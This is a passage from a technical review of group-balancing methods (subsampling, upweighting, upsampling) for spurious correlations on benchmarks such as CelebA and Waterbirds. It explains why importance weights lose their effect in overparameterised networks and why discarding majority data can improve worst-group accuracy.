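LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) warn in *The Group Robustness is in the Details* that the names vary between papers, and they call subsampling "subsetting". They also define upweighting slightly differently, giving the larger class a weight of 1 and the smaller class a weight equal to the ratio of the larger class's size to the smaller's. The relative weights are the same as above, so only the overall scale of the loss differs.

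Labeling the groups is the most demanding part of group balancing. For CelebA, someone has to record the sex of the person in each of the 162,770 training images. Computing time matters less, and subsampling reduces it. Idrissi and colleagues report median times per epoch (one pass through the training data) of 39 minutes for ERM and RWY, 33 for RWG, 19 for SUBY and 5 for SUBG. These figures somewhat overstate SUBG's speed advantage, because its epochs contain fewer examples and it may need more of them. Its best Waterbirds run took about 175 epochs, compared with 3 for RWG. If a SUBG epoch is one pass over the 224 images it keeps, that run processed about 39,000 images, while the RWG run processed about 14,000. On CelebA, SUBG did process far fewer images than RWG, roughly 45,000 compared with a million.

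Kumar and Rose upsample by copying examples before training until every group is as large as the largest. On CelebA this would produce 286,516 images, making each epoch 76% longer.

### Why balancing the classes leaves the correlation in place

Class balancing needs no attribute labels, but it gives every blond person in CelebA the same weight, so it can't change the mix of men and women within the blond class. Men make up 5.7% of the blond class and 48.3% of the non-blond class, both before and after balancing. The table gives each group's share of the total weight.

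| CelebA group | Ordinary training | Class balancing | Group balancing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, not blond | 44.0% | 25.9% | 25% |
| Men, not blond | 41.1% | 24.1% | 25% |
| Women, blond | 14.1% | 47.1% | 25% |
| Men, blond | 0.9% | 2.9% | 25% |
| Blond share among women | 24.2% | 64.6% | 50% |
| Blond share among men | 2.0% | 10.6% | 50% |

After group balancing, half the men and half the women are blond, so sex carries no information about the label. Class balancing, however, raises the correlation between being blond and being a woman from 0.31 to 0.48. Predicting that women are blond and men are not, which was no help in the original data, is right 71.3% of the time in the class-balanced data, against 50% for a constant guess. Class balancing more than triples blond men's share of the weight, but it also makes sex a more useful shortcut for the network.

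In terms of the three factors from Bayes' theorem, class balancing equalises the base rates of the labels but doesn't change the association between attribute and label. The odds ratio is one measure of that association. In CelebA, the odds of being blond are 15.4 times as high for women as for men. Class balancing raises both odds by the same factor, so the ratio stays at 15.4. Group balancing reduces it to 1.

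SUBY can also shrink a minority group. LaBonte and colleagues explain that this happens when the group belongs to the larger class. In Waterbirds, SUBY cuts the landbirds from 3,682 to 1,113, which reduces the landbirds on water from 184 to about 56. In CelebA, the only small group is the blond men, who belong to the smaller class, so SUBY keeps all 1,387 of them. As this account predicts, LaBonte and colleagues found that SUBY lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and raised it on CelebA. In each of the four standard benchmarks, SUBY keeps all or nearly all of the smallest group. This rules out, for those datasets, Idrissi and colleagues' suggestion that SUBY may do badly because it can leave out the smallest groups altogether.

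Both kinds of balancing distort the probabilities that a classifier outputs. Kumar and Rose note that oversampling a rare outcome tends to produce algorithms that overestimate its risk. In CelebA, class balancing multiplies the odds of "blond" by 5.7, so a classifier that has learned the class-balanced data perfectly will output 50% for a kind of photograph in which 15% of the people are blond. Group balancing multiplies the odds by 48 for men, so an output of 50% for a man corresponds to a true rate of 2%. This helps explain why a classifier can have high worst-group accuracy but low precision. Anyone who needs probabilities rather than labels has to correct the outputs.

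### Upweighting and upsampling agree only on average

Upweighting and upsampling have the same expected gradient, but the individual steps can differ greatly. Upweighting draws batches in the ordinary way, so with 64 CelebA images per batch, about 58% of batches contain no blond men. When a blond man does appear, his loss is multiplied by 29. Under upsampling by group, a batch contains 16 blond men on average, each with a weight of 1.

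An and colleagues show how large weights can make training unstable even when the expected gradient is correct. Their example has a single parameter $\theta$ and two groups, with the better solution at $\theta=1$ and a worse one at $\theta=-1$. For positive $\theta$, only the second group produces a gradient, equal to $\theta-1$. This group makes up 60% of the population but 10% of the training data, so its weight is 6. With a learning rate of 0.5, each draw from it changes the distance from the solution as follows:

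$$\theta_{\text{new}}-1=(1-0.5\times 6)(\theta-1)=-2(\theta-1)$$

Each draw from the second group doubles the error and changes its sign. Starting from 1.1, five such draws take $\theta$ through 0.8, 1.4, 0.2 and 2.6 to −2.2, on the side of the worse solution. Resampling uses no weights, so the factor is $1-0.5=0.5$ and the error halves. A smaller learning rate would fix this example, but An and colleagues also built one in which upweighting drifts away from the better solution at a rate of 0.12.

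In *Upsample or Upweight?* (2024), Li, Xu and colleagues studied the same question for translation models, where the categories are languages. They proved that the two methods are equivalent when every step uses the whole dataset, and that upweighting has at least as much gradient variance when steps use random samples. They then trained a model to translate English into Czech, with 56 million sentence pairs, and Romanian, with 600,000. The variance of the gradient norm between batches was 2.25 with upweighting and 0.62 with upsampling. Upsampling converged faster, though in a similar experiment with French it overfitted the Romanian data when they sampled Romanian most heavily. Given enough training, the two methods reached the same validation loss. *Bias Mimicking* (2022) applied both methods to groups defined by class and attribute. It reports that upweighting did poorly on some datasets,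 and attributes this to the method's instability under stochastic gradient descent.

### The price in data

Unequal weights make an average less precise, because a few heavily weighted examples dominate it. The usual measure of the loss is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted examples that would give the same precision. *On the implied weights of linear regression for causal inference* (2021) gives the standard formula, which the statistician Leslie Kish published in 1965. For weights $v_i$ that add up to 1, it is one divided by the sum of their squares. Under group balancing, each example in group $g$ has $v_i=1/(m\,n_g)$, so

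$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{1}{\sum_i v_i^2}=\frac{1}{\sum_g n_g\cdot\frac{1}{m^2n_g^2}}=\frac{m^2}{\sum_g 1/n_g}$$

For Waterbirds, this is 16 divided by 0.0245, or about 652. Subsampling by group keeps $m$ times the size of the smallest group, or $4\times56=224$ examples.

| Benchmark | Training examples | Effective size, group weights | Kept by SUBG | Kept by SUBY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 4,795 | 652 (13.6%) | 224 (4.7%) | 2,226 (46.4%) |
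| CelebA | 162,770 | 20,161 (12.4%) | 5,548 (3.4%) | 48,534 (29.8%) |
| MultiNLI | 206,175 | 27,771 (13.5%) | 9,126 (4.4%) | 205,866 (99.9%) |
| CivilComments (coarse) | 269,038 | 104,852 (39.0%) | 50,924 (18.9%) | 61,030 (22.7%) |

SUBG discards more than 95% of the data in three of the four benchmarks, but weighting the full dataset instead gains less than that figure suggests. The effective size of the weighted dataset is always less than $m$ times the size of the subset SUBG keeps, however many majority examples there are. On CelebA, it is 3.6 times as large, close to the limit of 4.

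The smallest group causes most of the reduction in effective sample size. Adding another 3,498 landbirds on land to Waterbirds would raise its effective size from 652 to 656, whereas adding another 56 waterbirds on land would raise it to 1,026. No form of balancing adds information about that group, because they all use the same 56 photographs.

These figures assume that the weights are unrelated to the quantity being averaged. The paper *balance* (2023), on software for weighting survey data, states this assumption for Kish's measure. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) makes a similar one when it derives the formula by setting the variance of a weighted average equal to that of a direct sample. If a network relies on the background, its loss probably varies more among waterbirds on land than among landbirds on land, and the true effective size would then be below 652. The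 formula also describes the precision of an average loss, not the accuracy of a trained network, so it cannot predict which method will score higher.

The effective sample size $n_{\text{eff}}$ is related to the noise in training. If gradients were equally large in every group, the mean squared gradient from a single draw would be $n/n_{\text{eff}}$ times as large under upweighting as under upsampling, a factor of 7.3 for Waterbirds and 8.1 for CelebA. Upsampling avoids this noise within each batch, but it provides no more distinct examples than upweighting does.

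Balancing makes sense only if the relationship between inputs and outcome differs between groups. Kumar and Rose simulated two groups, with 5,000 training examples in each run. When the relationship was the same in both groups, every balancing method only added noise. When it differed, upweighting and upsampling improved the ranking of cases in the underrepresented group. Their simulation did not include a spurious attribute, but a classifier that already ignored the background would be in the first situation.

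Balancing can also be partial. Kimura and Hino describe raising each importance weight to a power between 0 and 1, which introduces some bias but improves stability. With a power of ½ on CelebA, the effective size is about 127,700, compared with 20,161 under full balancing. But blond men then receive only 5.2% of the total weight, and the odds of being blond are still 3.9 times as high for women as for men. For class balancing, LaBonte and colleagues propose subsampling the larger class part of the way, for instance to twice the size of the smaller one, and then upsampling to balance the batches.

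### How much of the majority upsampling sees

Idrissi and colleagues argue that upsampling resembles subsampling if training stops early. Upsampling draws rare examples so often that the network soon sees them all, while it may have seen only part of the majority. The chance that a single draw misses a particular example among $N$ is $1-1/N$, so after $k$ draws the expected number of distinct examples is

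$$N\left(1-\Big(1-\frac1N\Big)^{k}\right)\approx N\big(1-e^{-k/N}\big)$$

They state that the best RWG model for CelebA stops after three epochs and has by then seen only 44% of the majority examples. The formula gives 83% after three epochs. Each epoch of RWG consists of 162,770 draws, half of them (81,385) from the 138,503 people who are not blond, and this covers 44% of these people after one epoch. Their list of best settings also gives a different stopping point, 6.2 epochs, by which time the network has seen about 97%.

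The argument is stronger for Waterbirds, where the best RWG run stopped after three epochs. By then the network had trained on about 64% of the photographs of landbirds on land. That is still around 2,250 different photographs, compared with the 56 that SUBG keeps from the same group.

The two methods differ just as much in how often they repeat each example. After 6.2 epochs of RWG on CelebA, the network has been trained on each image of a blond man about 182 times and each image of a non-blond woman 3.5 times on average. The best SUBG run stopped after 8.2 epochs, having used each image it kept about eight times, regardless of group. Upsampling therefore gives a large network far more opportunity to memorise individual images of blond men without learning anything that would help it recognise other blond men.

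## Why weights lose their effect in networks that fit the training data

Importance weights make the most difference to a model that cannot fit all of its data. Byrd and Lipton give the example of a straight line fitted to points on a curve. The line has to miss some of the points, and the weights affect which ones. An overparameterised network can fit every training example, so it does not have to fit some at the expense of others. The weights still affect how training proceeds, but they may have little effect on the final model.

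### Cats, dogs and paraphrases

Byrd and Lipton tested this in 2019 by training a convolutional network to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled photographs. They used 5,000 training images of each animal and reduced the weight of one class or the other by powers of two, giving 17 ratios from 256:1 to 1:256. At each ratio they trained nine networks for 1,000 epochs and recorded the share of test images that the networks labelled "dog".

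The weights had a large effect on this share early in training, but the effect faded, and by the end the share had no clear relationship to the weights. The networks all had test accuracies between 80% and 85% and tended to agree on individual images. On average, 82% of the 17 weightings gave a test image the same label, while 78% of the random starts within one weighting did. These figures are not quite comparable, because the first uses a majority vote over nine runs, and majority votes vary less than single runs.

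The result also held for text. Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. With the more extreme weights, the share of pairs that BERT labelled as paraphrases took more than 100 epochs to settle, whereas people typically fine-tune BERT for three or four. The image experiments also showed a delay, with the differences between weightings beginning to disappear long after the networks reached perfect training accuracy.

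Byrd and Lipton flipped the labels of 5% of the training images in each class. The networks could still fit the training set, and the weights still made little difference. This test addresses the possible objection that the best classifier is the same whatever the weights, because a photograph shows either a cat or a dog.

An L2 penalty on the network's parameters, as in ridge regression, preserved part of the weights' effect, and so did batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers. A deep residual network with batch normalisation still responded to the weights after 1,000 epochs, but did not when Byrd and Lipton removed the normalisation. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not preserve the effect. Subsampling had a lasting effect. When Byrd and Lipton discarded training images from one class, the networks assigned more test images to the other,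 and weighting the loss to compensate did not restore the balance.

All of these experiments weighted classes rather than groups. They show that weights can stop influencing a network, but not how much this harms the performance of a classifier that relies on a spurious attribute.

### A weight of 256 shifts the margin by 5.5

The explanation starts from the margin of an example, $m=y\,f(x)$, which is positive when the model classifies the example correctly and grows with the model's confidence. For large margins, the logistic loss is almost equal to the exponential loss $e^{-m}$. Multiplying that loss by a weight $w$ gives

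$$w\,e^{-m}=e^{-(m-\log w)}$$

The weighted example therefore has the same loss as an unweighted one whose margin is smaller by $\log w$. The difference is 5.5 for $w=256$ and 4.1 for group balancing on Waterbirds, where a waterbird on land counts 62 times as much as a landbird on land.

A shift of 5.5 is large when margins are around 5 and small when they are around 100. Suppose there is one minority example at $x=1$ with label $+1$, one majority example at $x=-1$ with label $-1$, and a model $f(x)=sx+b$. The margins are $s+b$ and $s-b$, so the weighted loss is

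$$w\,e^{-(s+b)}+e^{-(s-b)}$$

For any slope $s$, the loss is lowest at $b=\tfrac12\log w$, which is 2.77 for a weight of 256. But the slope has no best value, because once the model classifies both examples correctly, increasing $s$ always lowers the loss further. The boundary between the classes lies at $-b/s$, so it moves back toward the midpoint as the slope grows.

| Slope $s$ | Minority margin | Majority margin | Boundary |
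|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.8 | 2.2 | −0.55 |
| 10 | 12.8 | 7.2 | −0.28 |
| 50 | 52.8 | 47.2 | −0.06 |

The gap between the margins stays at 5.5, but their ratio approaches 1. This happens slowly because the slope grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Halving the shift requires doubling the slope, which means roughly squaring the number of steps. This fits the long delay in Byrd and Lipton's experiments.

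With many examples, those with the smallest margins come to dominate the loss because the exponentials of the others shrink much faster. Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that logistic regression on linearly separable data, meaning data that a straight boundary can divide without errors, converges in direction to the maximum-margin separator:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{MM}}=\arg\max_{\|\theta\|=1}\ \min_i\ y_i\,(x_i\cdot\theta)$$

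The maximum-margin boundary is the one whose nearest training example is as far away as possible. It depends on the examples' positions and labels but not on their weights. In *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) explain that giving an example a weight of 3 is the same as including it three times, and extra copies of a point don't change its distance from the boundary. The same argument applies to upsampling, which repeats examples. Subsampling is different because it can remove the points nearest to the boundary.

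In the two-example model, adding an L2 penalty of $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}s^2$ to the loss stops the slope growing when $s\,e^{s}=2\sqrt{w}/\lambda$. With a weight of 256, the boundary ends at −0.64 for $\lambda=0.1$, at −0.34 for $\lambda=0.001$ and at −0.19 for $\lambda=0.000001$. The weight now has a permanent effect, but the size of that effect depends on the penalty. Byrd and Lipton found this unsatisfactory because the theory of importance weighting gives no way to choose the penalty that would give a weight its intended effect. Dropout does not penalise large parameters, which may be why it made no difference. They had no firm explanation for the effect of batch normalisation, because the last layer's parameters still grew large when they used it.

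### What the theorems cover

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, worked out how weights affect the speed of training. For a linear model with exponential loss on separable data, they bounded the distance between the model's direction after $t$ steps and the maximum-margin direction. Up to a constant factor, the bound is

$$\frac{\log n+D_{\text{KL}}(p^*\,\|\,w)+M}{\gamma^*\,\log t}$$

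Here $\gamma^*$ is the largest achievable margin, $M$ limits how extreme the weights can be, and $p^*$ describes how much each training example contributes to the maximum-margin boundary. The term $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the weights $w$, scaled to sum to 1, are from $p^*$. The bound goes to zero for any permitted weights, but it is smaller when the weights are concentrated on the examples nearest to the boundary. Group weights depend only on group size, so they may not be concentrated on those examples.

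If the data are not separable, the weights do have a lasting effect. Xu and colleagues split such data into a part that a linear model can separate and a part that it cannot. On the inseparable part, the loss has a finite minimum whose position depends on the weights. The same is true when fitting a straight line to a curve.

Xu and colleagues showed that a neural network's normalised margin approaches its maximum whatever the weights, as long as the network can separate the data and the penalty on its parameters shrinks towards zero. *Neural Networks of Outcome Weighted Learning for Individualized Treatment Rules* (2026), a study of networks for choosing between two treatments, reaches a similar result for networks whose output quadruples when all their parameters double. Two networks with the same margin can still classify new examples differently, and the paper notes that if several solutions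 have the maximum margin, the weights may influence which one training finds.

Some methods emphasise rare or difficult examples by changing their weights during training. In *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) considered any method that assigns each example a weight at every step and then lowers the weighted average loss. This covers ERM, fixed importance weights and many methods that shift weight towards examples with high loss. Group DRO, for example, multiplies each group's weight at every step by a factor that grows exponentially with the group's loss.

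Their argument is easiest to follow for a linear model with squared loss and more parameters than examples. Each step changes the parameters by

$$\theta^{(t+1)}-\theta^{(t)}=-\eta\sum_{i=1}^{n}q_i^{(t)}\big(f^{(t)}(x_i)-y_i\big)\,x_i$$

where $q_i^{(t)}$ is the weight of example $i$ at step $t$. Changing the weights changes how much of each input $x_i$ the step adds, but the total change is always a combination of the same $n$ inputs. If the inputs are linearly independent, exactly one combination fits all $n$ labels. Every method that reaches zero training error from the same starting point must therefore end with the same parameters. Zhai and colleagues checked this on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. ERM, importance weighting and group DRO all converged to the same model.

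The result also holds for very wide networks trained with squared loss, and for linear models trained with logistic loss, where every method converges in direction to the maximum-margin separator. The convergence guarantee assumes that each example's weight settles at a value above zero. Subsampling violates this assumption because it gives the discarded examples a weight of zero.

An L2 penalty changes the outcome only if it is strong enough to keep the training loss well above zero. For wide networks with squared loss, Zhai and colleagues proved that if the training loss falls below $\epsilon$, the outputs differ from those of unpenalised ERM by at most an amount proportional to $\sqrt\epsilon$. In the experiment with six digits, the three methods still reached the same model with a penalty of 0.1, but with a penalty of 10 the training loss stayed above zero and the models differed.

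The corresponding result for logistic loss is much weaker. It guarantees that a penalised, reweighted network agrees with the maximum-margin classifier only on test points where that classifier's output exceeds a threshold proportional to $1/\sqrt{-\log 2\epsilon}$. Reducing the training loss from 0.001 to 0.000001 lowers this threshold by only 31%, so even when the training loss is tiny, the result does not rule out that weights affect predictions near the boundary.

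The theorems differ from practice in other ways. They cover wide networks that behave almost like linear models during training, whereas ordinary networks learn new features. Zhai and colleagues have no result for networks trained with logistic loss and no penalty, which is close to what Byrd and Lipton tested. The theorems also describe training without early stopping. They make it unsurprising that the weights lose their effect, but they do not establish how much effect remains when someone would normally stop training.

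### Losses designed to keep the effect

Wang and colleagues put the blame on the exponential tail of the standard loss rather than on the size of the network. They proposed a loss that falls more slowly, in proportion to $1/m^{\alpha}$ for large margins. Gradient descent on separable data then converges to the direction

$$\hat\theta_\alpha=\arg\min_{\|\theta\|=1}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{w_i}{\big(y_i\,x_i\cdot\theta\big)^{\alpha}}$$

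which does depend on the weights. In the two-example model with $\alpha=1$ and a weight of 256, the minority margin ends up 6.3 times as large as the majority margin, the cube root of 256. The boundary settles at −0.73 and stays there however long training continues. The exponential loss fixes the difference between the margins, while the polynomial loss fixes their ratio.

The cube root also matters for choosing the weights. Wang and colleagues analysed two classes with far more features than examples, where the majority class was $\tau$ times as large as the minority class. They proved that weighting the minority by about $\tau^3$, rather than the usual $\tau$, gives a low error on a balanced test set. If the imbalance is severe enough, the maximum-margin classifier has an error of at least 1/8 on the same test. So when training reaches the maximum-margin boundary regardless of the weights,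 the result can be poor for the minority.

They then trained networks on 2% of CelebA, a sample with only 33 blond men, and tested them on 180 images from each group. The table gives average accuracy over this balanced test set.

| Training on 2% of CelebA | Cross-entropy | Polynomial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Past perfect training accuracy, no weights | 79.6% | 78.5% |
| Past perfect training accuracy, usual weights | 79.3% | 80.7% |
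| Past perfect training accuracy, squared weights | 78.7% | 82.7% |
| Early stopping, usual weights | 84.9% | 84.0% |
| Early stopping, squared weights | 85.1% | 85.9% |

As predicted, when training continued past perfect training accuracy, weights did not improve test accuracy with cross-entropy but did with the polynomial loss. But stopping early raised the accuracy of weighted cross-entropy by 5.6 points, more than switching to the polynomial loss did. With early stopping, the difference between the two losses was too small to distinguish from noise, given standard errors of 0.4 to 0.9 points.

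On a version of the cats and dogs task with ten cats for every dog, the new losses did better. The polynomial loss reached 67.3% after tuning, compared with 62.5% for weighted cross-entropy with early stopping, although Wang and colleagues searched much more widely for the polynomial loss's settings. These losses depended heavily on tuning. A competing one scored 58.6% with settings around the range its inventors recommended and 69.3% after a wider search.

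The polynomial loss does less well on worst-group accuracy. On the CelebA sample it reached 53.3%, compared with 43.1% for cross-entropy. Combining it with group DRO gave 66.5%, and simply subsampling the groups gave 72.1%, although the subsampling result had a standard error of 8.6 points. Wang and colleagues list the same worst-group accuracy and standard error for cross-entropy with and without weights, so one of these entries may be a copying mistake.

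The competing loss comes from Kini, Oymak and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization*. It adjusts the logistic loss in three ways:

$$\omega_y\,\log\!\big(1+e^{\iota_y}\,e^{-\Delta_y\,y f(x)}\big)$$

The factor $\omega_y$ is an ordinary weight, $\iota_y$ is added inside the exponent, and $\Delta_y$ multiplies the model's output. For large margins, the loss is close to $\omega_y e^{\iota_y}e^{-\Delta_y m}$, so adding $\iota_y$ has the same effect as a weight of $e^{\iota_y}$, and that effect fades in the same way. Kini and colleagues proved that, for linear models on separable data, only $\Delta_y$ affects the model's final direction. If $\Delta_y$ is ½ for the minority class and 1 for the majority class, the minority class gets twice the margin of the majority class.

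At the start of training, when the model's output is zero, a small $\Delta_y$ scales down the minority class's gradient just as a small weight would, so the model initially learns that class more slowly. Kini and colleagues keep the additive term to counteract this.

The Waterbirds experiments used adjustments based on group size, without tuning their strength, and trained for 300 epochs. Worst-group accuracy was 68.1% for ERM, 70.1% with the additive term alone, 75.4% with the multiplicative term alone and 76.7% with both. Group DRO reached 75.2%, or 79.9% when combined with the multiplicative term. The standard deviations were around two points, so the multiplicative term's advantage over the additive term is fairly clear, but the lead over plain group DRO is not. The comparison did not include a weighted loss.

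The predicted difference between the terms was much smaller on a version of CIFAR-10 in which the ten classes ranged from common to rare. The additive term alone scored 80.81% and the combination 80.82%, compared with 71.9% for ordinary cross-entropy and 72.6% with weights. Kini and colleagues used the test set to choose the settings, so these scores are somewhat optimistic. Still, the additive term's effect should fade in the limit, yet after training of the usual length it scored about nine points higher than ordinary cross-entropy.

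### Why weights help early

Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, studied the period before the weights lose their effect. They trained a small network on four kinds of handwritten digit, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. With the ordinary loss, the network learned to tell the two common digits apart by step 40, the common digits from the rare ones by step 150, and the two rare digits from each other by step 183. With class weights, it learned all three distinctions by about step 70.

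A simplified two-layer linear model trained with squared loss offers an explanation for why common classes are learned before rare ones. The time the model needs to learn a distinction is inversely proportional to the distinction's strength in the labels, which grows with the square root of the number of examples. At a ratio of 10 to 1, the rare classes take about 3.2 times as long to separate as the common ones. Weights proportional to one over the square root of class size make these times equal. The model reaches the same end point with or without the weights, so they help only by making it learn the rare classes sooner. The digit experiment tracked training images from imbalanced classes with no spurious attribute, so it does not show how much the weights would improve worst-group accuracy.

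*Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) describes a small student-style replication of Byrd and Lipton's work on synthetic data and CIFAR-10. The weights again changed predictions early in training and lost their effect later. The replication adds little evidence to the original study but does not contradict its findings.

### Choosing a stopping point and a penalty

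Weights keep their effect as long as something prevents the margins from growing without limit. Early stopping is the simplest way, and it suits the short training runs common for pretrained networks. Idrissi and colleagues' best upsampling runs on Waterbirds and CelebA, for example, lasted only a few epochs. In Byrd and Lipton's experiments with BERT, the effect of extreme weights took more than 100 epochs to settle. A network fine-tuned for a few epochs is therefore far from the limit that the theorems describe, while one trained for hundreds of epochs without a penalty may be close to it.

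The stopping point then becomes part of the method. Wang and colleagues chose it by accuracy on validation data weighted to match the balanced test set, which requires group labels for the validation examples. Unweighted average accuracy would give little reason to stop before accuracy on the minority groups falls. Zhai and colleagues cite comparisons on real-world datasets in which reweighting methods did not significantly outperform ERM, even with early stopping.

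For importance weights to keep their effect, weight decay, which is equivalent to an L2 penalty under plain gradient descent, has to be strong enough to noticeably raise the training loss. With a small default value, the network may still fit all the training data, and the importance weights then lose their effect. Stronger decay reduces training accuracy somewhat, which Sagawa and colleagues accepted when they combined a strong penalty with group DRO. The importance weights and the penalty should be tuned together, since the effect of one depends on the other.

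Even when the model cannot fit all of its data, the standard weight may be too small. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, studied a linear classifier on top of a network's fixed features, with fewer features than examples. If the minority class makes up a share $\pi_+$ of the data and there are $\delta$ features per example, they found that the weight that equalises the two classes' errors under squared loss is

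$$\frac{1-\pi_+}{\pi_+}+\left(\frac{1-\pi_+}{\pi_+}-1\right)\frac{\delta}{2\pi_+-\delta}$$

When the minority class makes up 20% of the examples and there is one feature for every five examples, the formula gives a weight of 7, whereas the ratio of class sizes gives 4. The required weight grows without limit as the number of features approaches two for every five examples, and beyond that point no weight equalises the errors. The formula assumes that each class forms a symmetric Gaussian cloud, but Stromberg and colleagues saw the same trend when classifying hair texture in CelebA, where the best weight grew as they reduced the number of examples.

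## Why discarding data can beat reweighting, and when it does not

If upweighting has little effect on a network that fits all its training data, it should do little to improve worst-group accuracy in large networks. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) tested this in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* by upweighting the groups and varying model size.

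### Larger models did worse on the minority groups

For CelebA, they trained a small residual network at widths from 1 to 96. For Waterbirds, they passed the images through a fixed pretrained network, computed between 1 and 10,000 random projections of its features, and fitted an unregularized logistic regression to the projections.

| Upweighted model | Worst-group training error | Worst-group test error |
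|---|---|---|
| CelebA, width 1 | 12.4% | 25.6% |
| CelebA, wide networks | 0% | over 60% |
| Waterbirds, 90 random projections | 17.7% | 26.6% |
| Waterbirds, models that fit all the data | 0% | 42.4% at best |

Average test error fell as the models grew. But the large models had their highest test error on the smallest groups, blond men and waterbirds on land, although they classified every training example from those groups correctly. Sagawa and colleagues call this memorising, meaning that a model fits training examples through patterns that do not carry over to new ones.

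Without upweighting, worst-group error was above 50% on CelebA and around 44% on Waterbirds at every model size. Small models therefore relied on the spurious attribute too, and increasing model size removed the benefit of upweighting. This still needs an explanation, because a large model could have learned the same rule as a small one and memorised the few training examples that the rule got wrong.

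### Majority share and the noise in each feature

Sagawa and colleagues used a simulation with 3,000 training examples to look for the explanation. Each example had 100 core inputs, centred on the label $y=\pm1$ with variance 100, and 100 spurious inputs, centred on the attribute $a=\pm1$ with variance 1. The attribute equalled the label in 90% of examples. As with the images, a small upweighted model had the lowest worst-group error, 28.5%, while large ones levelled off at about 55%. When they replaced the spurious inputs with noise centred on zero, a large model did best.

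They then varied the majority share and the ratio of the core inputs' variance to the spurious inputs' variance. This ratio measures how informative the spurious feature is relative to the core one. Large models did worse than small ones only when both the majority share and the ratio were high. With equal group sizes, large models beat all the small ones. Small models did better only when the variance ratio was at least about 1.

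They hypothesise that large models tend towards the solution that memorises the fewest examples. A rough count supports this. The average of the 100 core inputs has a variance of 1 around the label, so its sign is wrong for 15.9% of examples, or 476 of the 3,000. The average of the spurious inputs almost always reveals the attribute, so a rule based on it fails only on the minority examples.

| Majority share | Variance ratio | Failures of the spurious rule | Failures of the core rule |
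|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 300 | 476 |
| 50% | 100 | 1,500 | 476 |
| 90% | 1 | 681 | 476 |

Only in the first row does the spurious rule leave fewer examples to memorise. Upweighting does not change any of these counts.

### What it costs to memorise an example

To make the argument precise, Sagawa and colleagues analysed a linear model with one core feature, one spurious feature and $N$ noise features. Each example's noise features form a vector with squared length of about $\sigma^2$. The model memorises an example by adding a multiple of that example's noise vector to the weights. When $N$ is very large, the noise vectors of different examples are almost at right angles, so this changes the output for that example and hardly any other.

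The maximum-margin classifier is also, up to scale, the one with the smallest squared weights among those that give every training example a margin of at least 1. Suppose it puts a weight of 1 on a noise-free spurious feature. Majority examples then have a margin of 1, but minority examples have a margin of −1 and need a lift of 2. Lifting one example by $c$ takes a multiple $c/\sigma^2$ of its noise vector, which adds $c^2/\sigma^2$ to the squared weights. With a weight of 1 on a core feature of variance 1 instead, about half of all examples fall short, and the average squared shortfall over the whole dataset is ½. The totals are

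$$\|w_{\text{spu}}\|^2\approx1+\frac{4\,n_{\min}}{\sigma^2},\qquad \|w_{\text{core}}\|^2\approx1+\frac{n}{2\sigma^2}$$

where $n_{\min}$ is the number of minority examples. With the sizes in the simulation, the memorising terms are $1{,}200/\sigma^2$ for the spurious feature and $1{,}500/\sigma^2$ for the core feature, so the spurious feature is cheaper. Subsampling the four groups to 150 examples each leaves all 300 minority examples but only 600 examples in total. The spurious feature still costs $1{,}200/\sigma^2$, while the core feature now costs $300/\sigma^2$.

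Sagawa and colleagues proved that the first of these quantities grows with $n_{\min}$ and the second with $n$, and extended the argument to classifiers that use both features. Under their conditions, a sufficiently large model has a worst-group error of at least 2/3, while a model with no noise features, trained with upweighting on very similar data, has a worst-group error below 1/4.

The theory's conditions require at least 2,000 majority examples for every minority example, far more than in benchmarks such as Waterbirds, which has 19. The theory also assumes that models rely on the spurious feature because it is less noisy than the core feature. As Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge, a real core feature could instead be accurate but more complicated.

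### Training on less than 5% of the data

The theory suggests removing majority examples, and this worked on both image datasets. After subsampling by group, larger models had lower worst-group error as well as lower average error. On CelebA, a large network trained on 3.4% of the images had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best upweighted model trained on all of them. If blond men were the worst group in both cases, this 10.5-point difference is larger than chance would normally produce in such a small test group. The two models' average errors were almost equal, at 11.1% and 11.3%, but both were higher than the 4.6% of a large ERM network.

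Subsampling also needed little regularisation. Sagawa and colleagues varied the L2 penalty from a billionth to 100 in models with 10,000 random projections. The subsampled models did reasonably well at most settings. The upweighted models did best with a penalty strong enough to leave some training errors, and ERM did badly at every setting.

The maximum-margin argument explains this difference because upweighting doesn't remove the points that determine the boundary. Subsampling Waterbirds by group removes 98% of the landbirds on land, including most of those that could have kept the boundary where it was. With a strong regularisation penalty, the example weights affect the boundary again, but on CelebA upweighted models still did best when they were small.

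### How far the majority reaches

*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) gives a geometric explanation that does not involve memorising. Large samples contain more extreme points than small ones, and the maximum-margin boundary depends on the extremes.

With a single feature, 10,000 majority examples might be centred at −4 and 100 minority examples at +4, both Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1. The majority example nearest the minority group lies on average at −0.15, which is 3.85 above its group's centre. The minority example nearest the majority group lies on average at 1.49, which is 2.51 below its group's centre. The boundary falls halfway between these two examples, at 0.67, which is too close to the minority. Subsampling the majority to 100 examples moves the boundary to about zero.

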